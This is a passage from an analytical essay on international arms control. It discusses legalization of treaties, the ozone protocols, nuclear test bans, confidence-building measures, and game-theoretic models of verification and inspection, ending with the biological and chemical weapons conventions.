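A suspicious government also learns less about its rival from soft law than from a binding treaty. Verdier notes in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* that an informal partner cannot prove its good faith by putting effort into ratification or by accepting a commitment that would be damaging to break. A state willing to cooperate may then be unable to distinguish itself from one that plans to exploit the agreement. Lipson adds that avoiding a ratification debate conceals how much domestic support a deal has. If that support is weak, the next government can easily drop the deal.

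Governments can partly avoid this choice by writing a binding treaty with clauses that let a state revise, adjust or renounce its commitments. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer compares these clauses to insurance policies, because they protect a state if the treaty turns out worse than it expected. They make states more willing to join, but they also make membership somewhat weaker evidence that a state will stay.

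### Opponents at home

In *Legalization, Trade Liberalization, and Domestic Politics* (2000), Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin questioned whether harder law produces more cooperation, as trade economists and political scientists had expected. They compared the loosely enforced trade rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) with the stricter ones of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995.

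In their account, precise rules can make an agreement harder to conclude but easier to keep, because they inform interest groups as well as governments. During negotiations, an industry that learns exactly how much protection it will lose has a reason to organise against the deal. Once the deal is in force, exporters who know they would be the target of retaliation have a reason to defend it. When strict penalties prevent politicians from temporarily suspending a commitment during a recession, those politicians may come under pressure to abandon it altogether.

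Goldstein and Martin accepted that the WTO was too young for their evidence to be conclusive. *The WTO and Domestic Political Disquiet* argues that the WTO's legal rules have not gone beyond what domestic politics will accept and are unlikely to do so soon, although it describes activist judges as a threat to domestic support. The effect of legalization also depends on who approves treaties. In Canada, the executive can conclude a treaty without a vote in parliament, so opponents have fewer chances to block it.

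This problem is probably worse for arms control than for trade. A precise limit on missiles or submarines shows which factories and military units will lose work, and they can lobby against ratification. But arms control has no obvious counterpart to the exporters. Millions of people benefit a little from a safer world, but few have a business that depends on the rival's compliance. If so, precise arms treaties face the opposition that Goldstein and Martin describe without gaining much of the later support.

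### Law beyond treaties and courts

Finnemore and Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to "Legalization"*, object that the three dimensions describe legal bureaucracy rather than law. The scheme has almost no place for customary law, which arises from what states do and regard as obligatory. Customary law still shapes the rules on the use of force. Many effective rules are also vague or have no judge. For example, states often settle maritime boundaries by the loose standard of "equity", and much environmental law relies on shared information and voluntary compliance.

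Finnemore and Toope also find Abbott and colleagues' account of obligation circular, because it describes the legal consequences of being bound but does not explain why anyone would feel bound. They attribute that feeling to legitimacy. People are more likely to accept a rule that they helped to make, that applies to everyone alike and that officials themselves follow.

Ellen Lutz and Kathryn Sikkink studied compliance with human rights law in Latin America on torture, disappearances and democratic government. Compliance was worst on torture, which had the hardest law, and best on democratic government, which had the softest. They attributed the improvement in human rights mainly to a wave of changing social norms.

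Three subjects are too few to show that hard law is useless, and governments may have written harder law on torture because torture was more difficult to stop. Abbott and colleagues had not claimed that legalization always improves compliance either. The point about legitimacy is more persuasive. The Baruch Plan would have been precise and binding and would have delegated a great deal of authority, but the Soviet Union expected the controlling authority to answer to governments friendly to the United States. More law of that kind would have made the plan less acceptable to Moscow. Armed rivals, though, cannot easily observe each other's sense of obligation, so a cautious government will still want a rule whose breach it can recognise.

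### Whether states would have complied anyway

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and interest, suspect that legal form results from cooperation rather than causing it. In making this case, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states usually comply with their treaties, but argued that many treaties require little more than the parties would have done without them. If so, high compliance is not evidence that law works, and agreements that require real sacrifices may need real enforcement.

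The objection is weaker in a Stag Hunt, where each side prefers restraint if the other will also show it. A treaty that asks only for what both sides prefer can still be valuable there, because each side learns what to expect from the other. Abram and Antonia Chayes (1993), whom Downs and colleagues were answering, also argued that compliance problems often have causes other than deliberate cheating. Clear rules and a place to discuss complaints would help with those problems. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, the realists are right that words alone change nothing. Legal form helps there only if it makes the consequences of cheating worse or retaliation more likely.

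Governments think that form matters, since they take great care over whether a text says "shall" or "should". There is less evidence that they are right. Williamson's *Hard Law, Soft Law, and Non-Law in Multilateral Arms Control* offered hypotheses about compliance, and Koremenos wrote that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested Lipson's ideas about informal agreements.

The laws of war provide a more direct test. In a 2007 article, the political scientist James Morrow examined how well warring states in the twentieth century observed rules such as those on prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. He reported that each side's conduct followed the other's more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. This finding qualifies Lamberth and Scharre's view that legal status matters little. Retaliation was also the main means of enforcing the rules in the wars Morrow studied,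 but shared law seems to have made it more consistent, perhaps because both armies knew which acts called for a response.

States that ratify the same treaty may also differ from those that don't in other ways, such as how well they control their troops, so ratification may not fully explain their compliance. An army usually learns quickly that its enemy has used gas or killed prisoners, whereas a treaty that defines a forbidden weapons programme just as clearly may not help anyone find it.

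## Tightening an agreement over time

Rivals can start with an agreement that is vague, non-binding or small and tighten it later. They can set stricter limits, so that each party gives up more, make the agreement more legally binding, or admit more members. Success in one of these doesn't guarantee success in the others. For example, 188 states have signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it is still not in force after 30 years.

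Diplomats often plan to tighten an agreement over time by starting with a framework convention, a general treaty that sets aims and procedures, and then negotiating protocols that set specific limits. A framework convention is weak evidence of what its signatories intend. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon expects governments that see no way to enforce real limits to avoid serious bargaining and sign vague agreements for political purposes, sometimes including frameworks for further talks. When it was signed in 1985, the convention on the ozone layer could easily have been one of these vague agreements.

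### The ozone agreements

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, break down the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties to do research, share information and take "appropriate measures", but set no limit on any chemical. Governments also agreed to begin talks on a protocol. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

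In the talks that led to the Montreal Protocol, the United States wanted to eliminate nearly all CFCs, while the European Community wanted little more than a cap on production capacity. They agreed on terms roughly midway between these positions in September 1987, then tightened the agreement twice within five years.

| Agreement | Limit on CFCs in industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | None |
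| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from 1989, and a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

The Montreal Protocol required the parties to review the science at least every four years and had an unusual procedure for adjusting the limits. If the parties could not reach consensus, two-thirds of them, representing at least half of all parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals, could tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list. The new schedule then bound every party, including those that had voted against it, without new ratification. Adding a chemical still required an amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it. The adjustments made in London in June 1990 took effect the following March, but the amendment adopted at the same meeting did not take effect until August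 1992. Frischmann (2003), in *A Dynamic Institutional Theory of International Law*, argues that states create institutions to adjust their commitments so that they do not have to renegotiate whenever circumstances change.

Trade measures discouraged countries from staying out of the agreement. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and they later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Such restrictions put more pressure on non-members as membership grows, because a country that stays out can no longer sell the restricted goods to customers that have joined. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992.

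The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply, but China and India still refused to join without help to pay for substitutes for the chemicals it restricted. In London, the richer members agreed to a fund of $160 million for the first three years, and promised up to $80 million more if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol.

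The demand for deeper cuts came mainly from outside the treaty. In March 1988, an American-led scientific panel reported that ozone was declining over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. A year later, the European Community decided to phase them out by the end of the century. The adjustment procedure quickly turned these intentions into binding dates. The trade measures and the fund did more to bring in members than to deepen the cuts, although wider membership made deep cuts easier to accept because production could not simply move abroad. The Vienna Convention probably contributed least, since governments could have started talks on limits without it.

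### How much cheap substitutes explain

American regulators estimated that the original Montreal cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion through 2075 and bring more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. By their estimates, the cuts would have been worthwhile even if no other country had made them, so the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, did not face a prisoner's dilemma. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler later found that many countries had cut their emissions before the protocol required it, and concluded that the treaty largely formalized cuts that governments were already willing to make.

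The protocol's other limits suggest that its procedures were not enough without good substitutes, though this is only a rough test. The same members used the same procedures for chemicals that were harder to replace, such as methyl bromide, which kills pests in soil. American growers of strawberries and tomatoes said they had no adequate alternative to it. Industrialised countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but that year the other parties gave the United States exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption.

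But the protocol also helped create the substitutes. DuPont had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when American regulation began to seem unlikely, and revived it when limits seemed likely again. A firm has little reason to develop a more expensive refrigerant unless its competitors will also have to give up the cheap one.

An agreement that the parties expect to tighten can discourage investment in clean technology. A country that has already invested can cut its emissions cheaply, so its partners will press it to accept a lower limit next time. Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) shows that countries that foresee this may invest so little that a short-term agreement leaves them worse off than none. The Montreal Protocol reduced the problem by applying the same percentage cuts to each industrialised country's 1986 level, so a country could not get a larger allowance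 by delaying its cuts. Arms negotiators would find it harder to choose a neutral baseline year, because a state that had just finished a build-up would want the current year and its rival would want an earlier one.

### Nuclear testing

The nuclear powers also started with partial measures and promised more, but with much less success. After their moratorium collapsed in 1961, they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not cover underground tests. Its preamble committed them to seek a permanent end to all tests. As Fearon notes, the ban was largely self-enforcing, because each side could easily see if the other resumed atmospheric testing and respond by resuming its own. Testing moved underground, and each superpower carried out more than half of its tests after the treaty.

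The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, which left plenty of room to develop new weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union said they would observe the limit, but the treaty stalled in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. In 1988, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site to compare methods of estimating yields. The treaty became legally binding in 1990, with stronger verification but the same 150-kiloton limit.

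Changing the 1963 treaty required a majority that included the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. In January 1991, a group of non-nuclear states called a conference to turn it into a complete test ban. The United States and Britain opposed the change, and either could have vetoed it. The ozone rules, by contrast, allowed a large majority to tighten limits over the objections of a few members. But nuclear powers seem unlikely to accept such a rule for their weapons, so the veto was probably both an obstacle to a complete ban and a result of their unwillingness to stop testing.

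The end of the Cold War did more than any procedure to tighten limits on nuclear testing. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990. Congress imposed a nine-month halt on American tests in 1992, and President Clinton extended it in July 1993 and announced plans for talks on a global ban, as Truthdig's *The De Facto Nuclear Test Ban Is Under Threat* recounts. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to three.

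To enter into force, the test ban treaty needs ratification by all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear reactors. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications, provided they covered two-thirds of world consumption. The longer list was meant to ensure that no potential nuclear power stayed outside, but it gave each of the 44 a veto. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists nine whose ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

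States have nevertheless limited nuclear testing more than the law requires. All five recognised nuclear powers have had declared moratoria since 1996, as Rusten notes in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2026). India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998, and North Korea, the only country to test this century, last did so in 2017.

President Trump put that restraint in doubt in October 2025, when he said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" because other countries were testing. His energy secretary denied any plan to resume testing, and the United States had not done so by late September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Earlier in 2026, American officials had accused China of conducting a very small test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, which China denies. The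 Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian stations are inconclusive. Short-notice inspections might settle such a dispute, but the treaty allows them only once it enters into force.

Governments are now looking for partial substitutes. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported that the Trump administration is pushing for the US and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA (2026)). These steps don't require the Senate to approve a treaty, but they give inspectors no right of access.

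### From Helsinki to Vienna

European governments repeatedly tightened a set of military confidence-building measures, modest steps that reduce fear without limiting weapons, but never turned them into a treaty. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Inviting foreign observers was optional. The Soviet Union had to announce exercises only within 250 kilometres of its European borders.

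In Stockholm in 1986, the same states lowered the notification threshold for exercises to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, doubled the notice period to 42 days and extended the rules to the Urals. They had to invite observers to exercises of more than 17,000 troops. A state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection, and the host had to accept up to three a year. The Soviet Union had never before agreed to such inspections on its own territory, and it accepted much more intrusive ones in the 1987 missile treaty. The Vienna Document of 1990 added yearly exchanges of information on forces and military budgets, and a 1992 revision cut the notification threshold to 9,000 troops.

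Precision changed the most of the three dimensions of legalization. The commitments remained political, but they became stricter and clearer. The weak early rules may have helped by giving governments practice and a list of specific shortcomings to fix. But the largest advances came after Gorbachev took power and decided he wanted better relations with the West, so the Helsinki process was probably more a means of tightening the rules than the reason they were tightened.

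Later events support this. The participants last updated the Vienna Document in 2011, and Russia blocked further revisions after it annexed Crimea. Russia also often used an exemption for exercises called without warning to the troops involved. In February 2022, Ukraine used the document's procedure to demand an explanation of the Russian forces on its border. Russia didn't answer and invaded less than two weeks later.

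### Choosing the first members

In the ozone and Helsinki cases, states with very different preferences wrote the first rules together. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that a multilateral organisation may have good reason to start with fewer members than it eventually wants and admit the rest later.

Suppose five states would like to cut a weapon by 80, 70, 60, 30 and 20 per cent, and any decision needs consensus. If all five negotiate together, the least willing can hold the cut to 20 per cent. If the three most willing start alone, they can agree on 60 per cent and offer the others membership on those terms. Later members cannot loosen the limit, because that would also need consensus. But they will join only if they prefer a 60 per cent cut inside the agreement to staying outside, so the founders may need something like the ozone regime's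 trade measures or fund.

Gilligan (2004) questions whether successful institutions grew this way. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade admitted some of the world's most protectionist countries, including India, and the International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members and little apparent concern for how committed they were. However, *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that both the General Agreement and the World Trade Organization increased trade most when they had the fewest members. This is consistent with newcomers weakening an institution, but later members may instead have had less to gain, or joined after tariffs had fallen elsewhere.

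Starting with a small group of willing states suits pollution and trade better than an arms race between two powers. Three states can benefit from cutting tariffs among themselves, but they gain much less from giving up a weapon if the state they fear has not joined. Where only two states have the dangerous technology, there is no smaller group to start with, and a pact among their allies would not limit the competition between the two rivals.

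### How long each stage should last

A fixed term lets the parties find out how an agreement works before they commit permanently. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that fixed terms are most useful when the parties expect to gain from cooperation but do not know how the gains will be divided. A government that fears a poor share of the gains may refuse a permanent treaty but accept a temporary one, because it can demand better terms when the treaty expires. Renegotiation takes time and may fail, so a short term is worthwhile only if the parties are likely to learn something that would change the terms. In a random sample of treaties, Koremenos found that limited duration was more common where uncertainty was greater.

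The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed this pattern. Italy, West Germany and others worried that it would handicap their civilian nuclear industries, and did not want to bind themselves indefinitely. The treaty entered into force in 1970 for 25 years, after which the parties would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent, as part of a bargain in which the nuclear powers promised to finish negotiating the comprehensive test ban by 1996. The renewal date gave states without nuclear weapons a rare chance to press for a deeper commitment, but only once, because the permanent treaty no longer comes up for renewal.

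Short terms also make bargaining easier, by Fearon's account. A longer future makes cheating less attractive, as it does in any repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it also makes a favourable deal more valuable and therefore worth holding out for. In his model, two states prefer different agreements, and each waits for the other to give way before cooperation can begin. Let D be the yearly difference between a state's better and worse deal, c₁ and c₂ the yearly costs to the two states of having no agreement, and r the rate at which they discount the future. A low r corresponds to a discount factor close to 1. If neither side gives way at once, the average delay is

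D / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)].

With D at 1, both costs at 5 and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the average delay is one year. At 2 per cent, it is five years. More patient states would be better at keeping the agreement but would take longer to reach it. Halving D at the 10 per cent rate reduces the average delay to under six months, so a compromise that leaves less to fight over also shortens the delay. The model allows only two possible deals, and Fearon acknowledges that the effect of patience is less certain when states can make any offer they like.

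He also finds that states settle faster when the gains from cooperation will last only a short time. This favours short stages, but his examples are tasks that end, such as a joint intervention in currency markets. In a lasting rivalry, both sides may expect the terms of one stage to become the starting point for the next. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, ran for five years and froze American land-based missile launchers at 1,054 and Soviet ones at about 1,600. Its short term made the unequal numbers easier to accept in Washington, but the Senate, in approving it, demanded that any later treaty give the United States equal limits, which made the next negotiation harder.

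### Whether a weak start removes the pressure for more

A weak first agreement may satisfy voters and leaders enough that they stop asking for a strong one. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, show that a weak agreement need not prevent a stronger one. In their model, countries negotiate, see which of them join, and can abandon the result in any later period and negotiate again. No country can make long-term promises or impose sanctions.

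In a simple example with ten countries, a country gains 1 per period by polluting, and its pollution harms every country, including itself, by 0.4. If all ten pollute, each gets −3. Members of an agreement stop polluting if that benefits them as a group, which takes at least three members. With three members, each member gets −2.8 and each outsider gets −1.8. No other country gains by joining, and in a single round of talks this weak agreement is the only stable one. With eight members, each member would get −0.8, but any of them could do better for one period by leaving.

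Repeated talks make the larger agreement possible. In Karp and Sakamoto's model, with a discount factor of 0.9, an eight-member agreement can last if each round of talks has between a 13 and a 32 per cent chance of producing it, a range they call "sober optimism". Above that range, a member can leave in the hope of being an outsider to the next large agreement. Below it, the seven remaining members would rather carry on than risk new talks, so leaving goes unpunished. At 25 per cent, the countries would go through an average of three weak agreements before reaching the eight-member one.

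The weak agreements do no harm in this model because their members drop them at the first opportunity. Karp and Sakamoto also assume that a failed agreement does not change the chance of success in the next round, which rules out any complacency it might cause. Their result therefore supports a weak agreement that is easy to reopen. Harstad reaches a compatible conclusion from a model with investment, in which a small group of members may prefer a short agreement because more countries might join the next one.

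The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the best historical evidence for the worry that a partial agreement can weaken the push for a stronger one. Fallout had driven the protests of the 1950s, and the treaty largely removed it, so public interest faded while testing continued underground. To win the Senate's approval, Kennedy had also promised the military an active programme of underground tests, which gave the weapons laboratories a stake in continuing them. A complete ban was not on offer in 1963, but the partial treaty probably made one harder to get later.

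A partial limit is more likely to lead to a stricter one if the remaining danger is easy to see. The ozone hole kept growing after the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, and the scientific reviews that the treaty required repeatedly showed that a 50 per cent cut in CFCs was not enough.

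## Agreements when cheating is hard to see

Anyone could follow the growth of the ozone hole in published measurements, but a government that breaks an arms agreement usually hides the breach. The threshold discount factor of 0.32 rests on the assumption that the victim would see the breach before the next period began. Verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties are keeping an agreement, can make such timely detection more likely but seldom certain.

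### How much detection deters

Let d be the probability that a state detects its rival's cheating in time to respond. An undetected cheater gets T. A detected one falls back to R, because the other side starts racing before the cheater has gained anything. Compliance pays C, so it is at least as good as cheating when

C ≥ (1 − d)T + dR, or d ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32.

This matches the threshold discount factor because the cheater's payoff is a weighted average of T and R in both cases. In the repeated game, a cheater gets T for one period, which carries a share 1 − δ of the total weight, and R for the rest. Here it gets T with probability 1 − d and R with probability d. Either way, cheating stops being worthwhile once R carries 32 per cent of the weight.

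Inspectors could therefore miss two violations in three and still deter this cheater. A party with a stronger temptation to cheat (T = 6) would comply only if the chance of detection were at least 70 per cent. False alarms also raise the required chance of detection. If a complying state faces a 10 per cent chance that a mistaken accusation will set off a race, the value of compliance falls to 2.35 and the required chance rises from 32 to 39 per cent.

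### Deterrence and safety

This condition concerns only what the cheater stands to gain. But a state that keeps its word also has to consider what happens if deterrence fails, perhaps because it has underestimated its rival's temptation. Suppose it thinks the rival will cheat with probability p. Compared with mutual racing, the agreement makes it better off by C − R if the rival complies and worse off by R − S if the rival cheats undetected. It should sign only if

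(1 − p)(C − R) ≥ p(1 − d)(R − S).

With S at 0.6, being cheated is only slightly worse than racing, so a state could sign even if it thought cheating likely. Suppose instead that S is −30, because an undetected breakout could mean losing a war. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, the state should sign only if it puts the chance of cheating below about 7 per cent. If the chance of detection were 95 per cent, it could accept a 49 per cent chance of cheating. Governments therefore have good reason to ask for more verification than deterrence alone requires.

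Detection also has to lead to a response. The strategist Fred Iklé warned in *After Detection—What?* (1961) that a violator fears only what its victim will do about the evidence. Suppose a rival needs 12 months to complete a decisive weapon and its victim needs four months to prepare an answer. The response window, the time in which the victim can detect the breakout and still answer it, is then eight months. A 5 per cent chance of discovery each month gives a 34 per cent chance over eight months, which is just enough to deter. If the rival could finish in six months, as it might if AI sped up its research, the window would shrink to two months and the monthly chance of discovery would have to exceed 17 per cent.

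### Inspectors who learn too much

States could make cheating easier to detect by allowing more inspection, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why they often refuse. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. The inspecting state needs enough access to be sure that the other is complying, but too much gives it an advantage that it may prefer to use.

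In their model, one state can arm in secret, and its rival can respond with an arms race, sanctions or war. Arming is attractive because a stronger state gets better terms in the two states' disputes. Under a deal, the rival offers better terms in return for restraint. Let G be what the two gain in total by avoiding conflict, W the improvement in the first state's position if it succeeds in arming, and k the cost of trying. An attempt succeeds within a period with probability λ, and the rival detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. The state will keep a deal that relies only on the rival's own intelligence if

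δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλW − k.

The right side is the expected benefit of trying to arm. The left side is the reward the state would lose, weighted by the chance that its rival finds out. The rival may detect the attempt, or the new weapon may work and the state may reveal it to get better terms.

For example, suppose that peace is worth 10 in total, while conflict would leave the rival with 5 and the first state with 3, so that G is 2. If W is 5.5, k is 0.1, λ is 0.2 and δ is 0.9, the deal requires a 37 per cent chance of detection. Satellites and spies that offer only a 20 per cent chance are not enough. Inspections could help, but if they raise the rival's payoff from conflict above about 6, the rival will prefer to exploit what it has learned. Visits to declared sites might raise the chance of detection to 50 per cent and the rival's conflict payoff to 5.5, which satisfies both sides. Visits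 to any site at any time might raise the chance of detection to 95 per cent but the rival's conflict payoff to 7, and the first state would refuse. If even limited visits revealed as much as that, no level of inspection would work.

Coe and Vaynman prove that without the trade-off between transparency and security, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the parties could keep adding inspectors. Even a slow response to cheating would be acceptable, since a state that learns of a breach at once is no worse off than it would have been with no deal. This seems too optimistic about a state that has disarmed, because such a state would respond more slowly than one that had been racing all along.

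Their best evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996 but continued to obstruct United Nations inspectors. Almost all the blocked visits were to presidential palaces or to the security office that had both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials privately discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. These recordings are stronger evidence of their motive than complaints about spies, which a government with hidden weapons would also have made. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

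The trade-off also helps explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could tell whether they had. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

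The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off was not necessarily the main obstacle in every case, since the rivals may also have disagreed about who should end up stronger. One way to ease the trade-off is to send inspectors from an outside body that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides must trust that body, and the CIA's activities in Iraq have given many governments reason not to.

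### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

Some technologies make it harder to verify an agreement without exposing secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish their military and civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

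| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checking | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and space weapons since 1970: no agreements |

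Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fall there. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for them. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban, and that inspections intrusive enough to help would reveal too much about other American systems. Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall in the dead zone too, because inspectors would need to look inside the software. Some later proposals would have inspectors monitor chips instead.

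### From counting silos to counting warheads

The superpowers mostly limited what they could check. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept them on their own territory. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, limited launchers instead, mainly missile silos and submarine launch tubes. Each side could count these by satellite, but not the missiles in storage or the warheads on each missile. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its own launchers from them.

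Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the rockets. In 1962, American intelligence had trouble distinguishing Soviet military missiles from space rockets because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971, the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. The explanations are compatible, since a clearer photograph of a launch site helps only if a missile site looks different from a space centre.

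The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces (INF) covered mobile missiles, which satellites could not follow. American negotiators at first demanded inspections at any site at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American weapons plants. The final treaty allowed short-notice visits to listed sites and permanent monitoring outside one missile factory on each side.

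The Soviet factory also made a permitted missile, the SS-25, that closely resembled the banned SS-20. Inspectors used a scanner at the gate to check what was leaving without seeing the details of the permitted missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device, which told the two missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Better equipment was one reason for the agreement. Another was that Gorbachev and his colleagues had concluded that their generals opposed inspection more to hide disorganisation than to protect military power.

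START, the 1991 treaty on strategic arms, combined inspections with an exchange of data. Each side listed its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations and technical characteristics, and reported changes. Inspectors could then compare a sample with the list instead of searching an entire country, and any unlisted missile they found was evidence of cheating. The treaty also assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. Inspectors could choose a missile and look under its nose cone to confirm that it carried no more than that number, while covers hid the warheads' design.

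Its successor, New START, was in force from 2011 until February 2026. It counted the warheads actually on each missile and allowed up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. If one missile in ten carried undeclared warheads, ten random checks would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one in 50 did, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. Sampling is therefore better at deterring large-scale cheating than at finding the few hidden warheads that would matter if both arsenals were small.

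### The biological weapons ban

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding and bans an entire class of weapons, but it did not create an inspectorate. It prohibits making or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto any action.

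The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it operated through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories founded after the signing. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a breach but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, but Russia never let foreign inspectors into its main military biological laboratories.

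In 1995, the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters but would put American biodefence and trade secrets at risk. Both complaints could be true, since the same fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, and visits intrusive enough to tell which might reveal much else. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude that Washington had already opposed routine inspections in the 1990s, mainly to protect its biodefence programme, even though it knew by then what the Soviet Union had done.

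The convention has 189 member countries but still no independent inspectors (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). A working group that the members created in 2022 is considering compliance and verification along with six other topics. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group's August 2026 session made progress on a body to review new science, but delegates remained divided over export controls on biological materials and equipment. Five days of negotiation then remained, and CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives December as the deadline. The group can only recommend measures to a conference of all members in 2027, so inspections would not start soon even if the delegates agreed on them.

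### The chemical weapons contrast

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors visit both. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes, under the inspectors' supervision. Chemical companies won limits on what inspectors may see, to protect their trade secrets.

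Vaynman and Volpe's two measures do not explain why chemical weapons got inspectors and biological weapons did not. Vaynman and Volpe score the modern forms of both technologies as hard to distinguish from civilian work, with few military uses and many civilian ones, yet they place biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it. The quantity of material needed probably explains more. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and making that much requires plants, ingredients and stores that inspectors can examine. A laboratory can keep a germ in a freezer and grow a stock when needed, so inspectors have less to find and less time to find it. The chemical industry also supported its treaty, while drug companies were much warier of the biological protocol.

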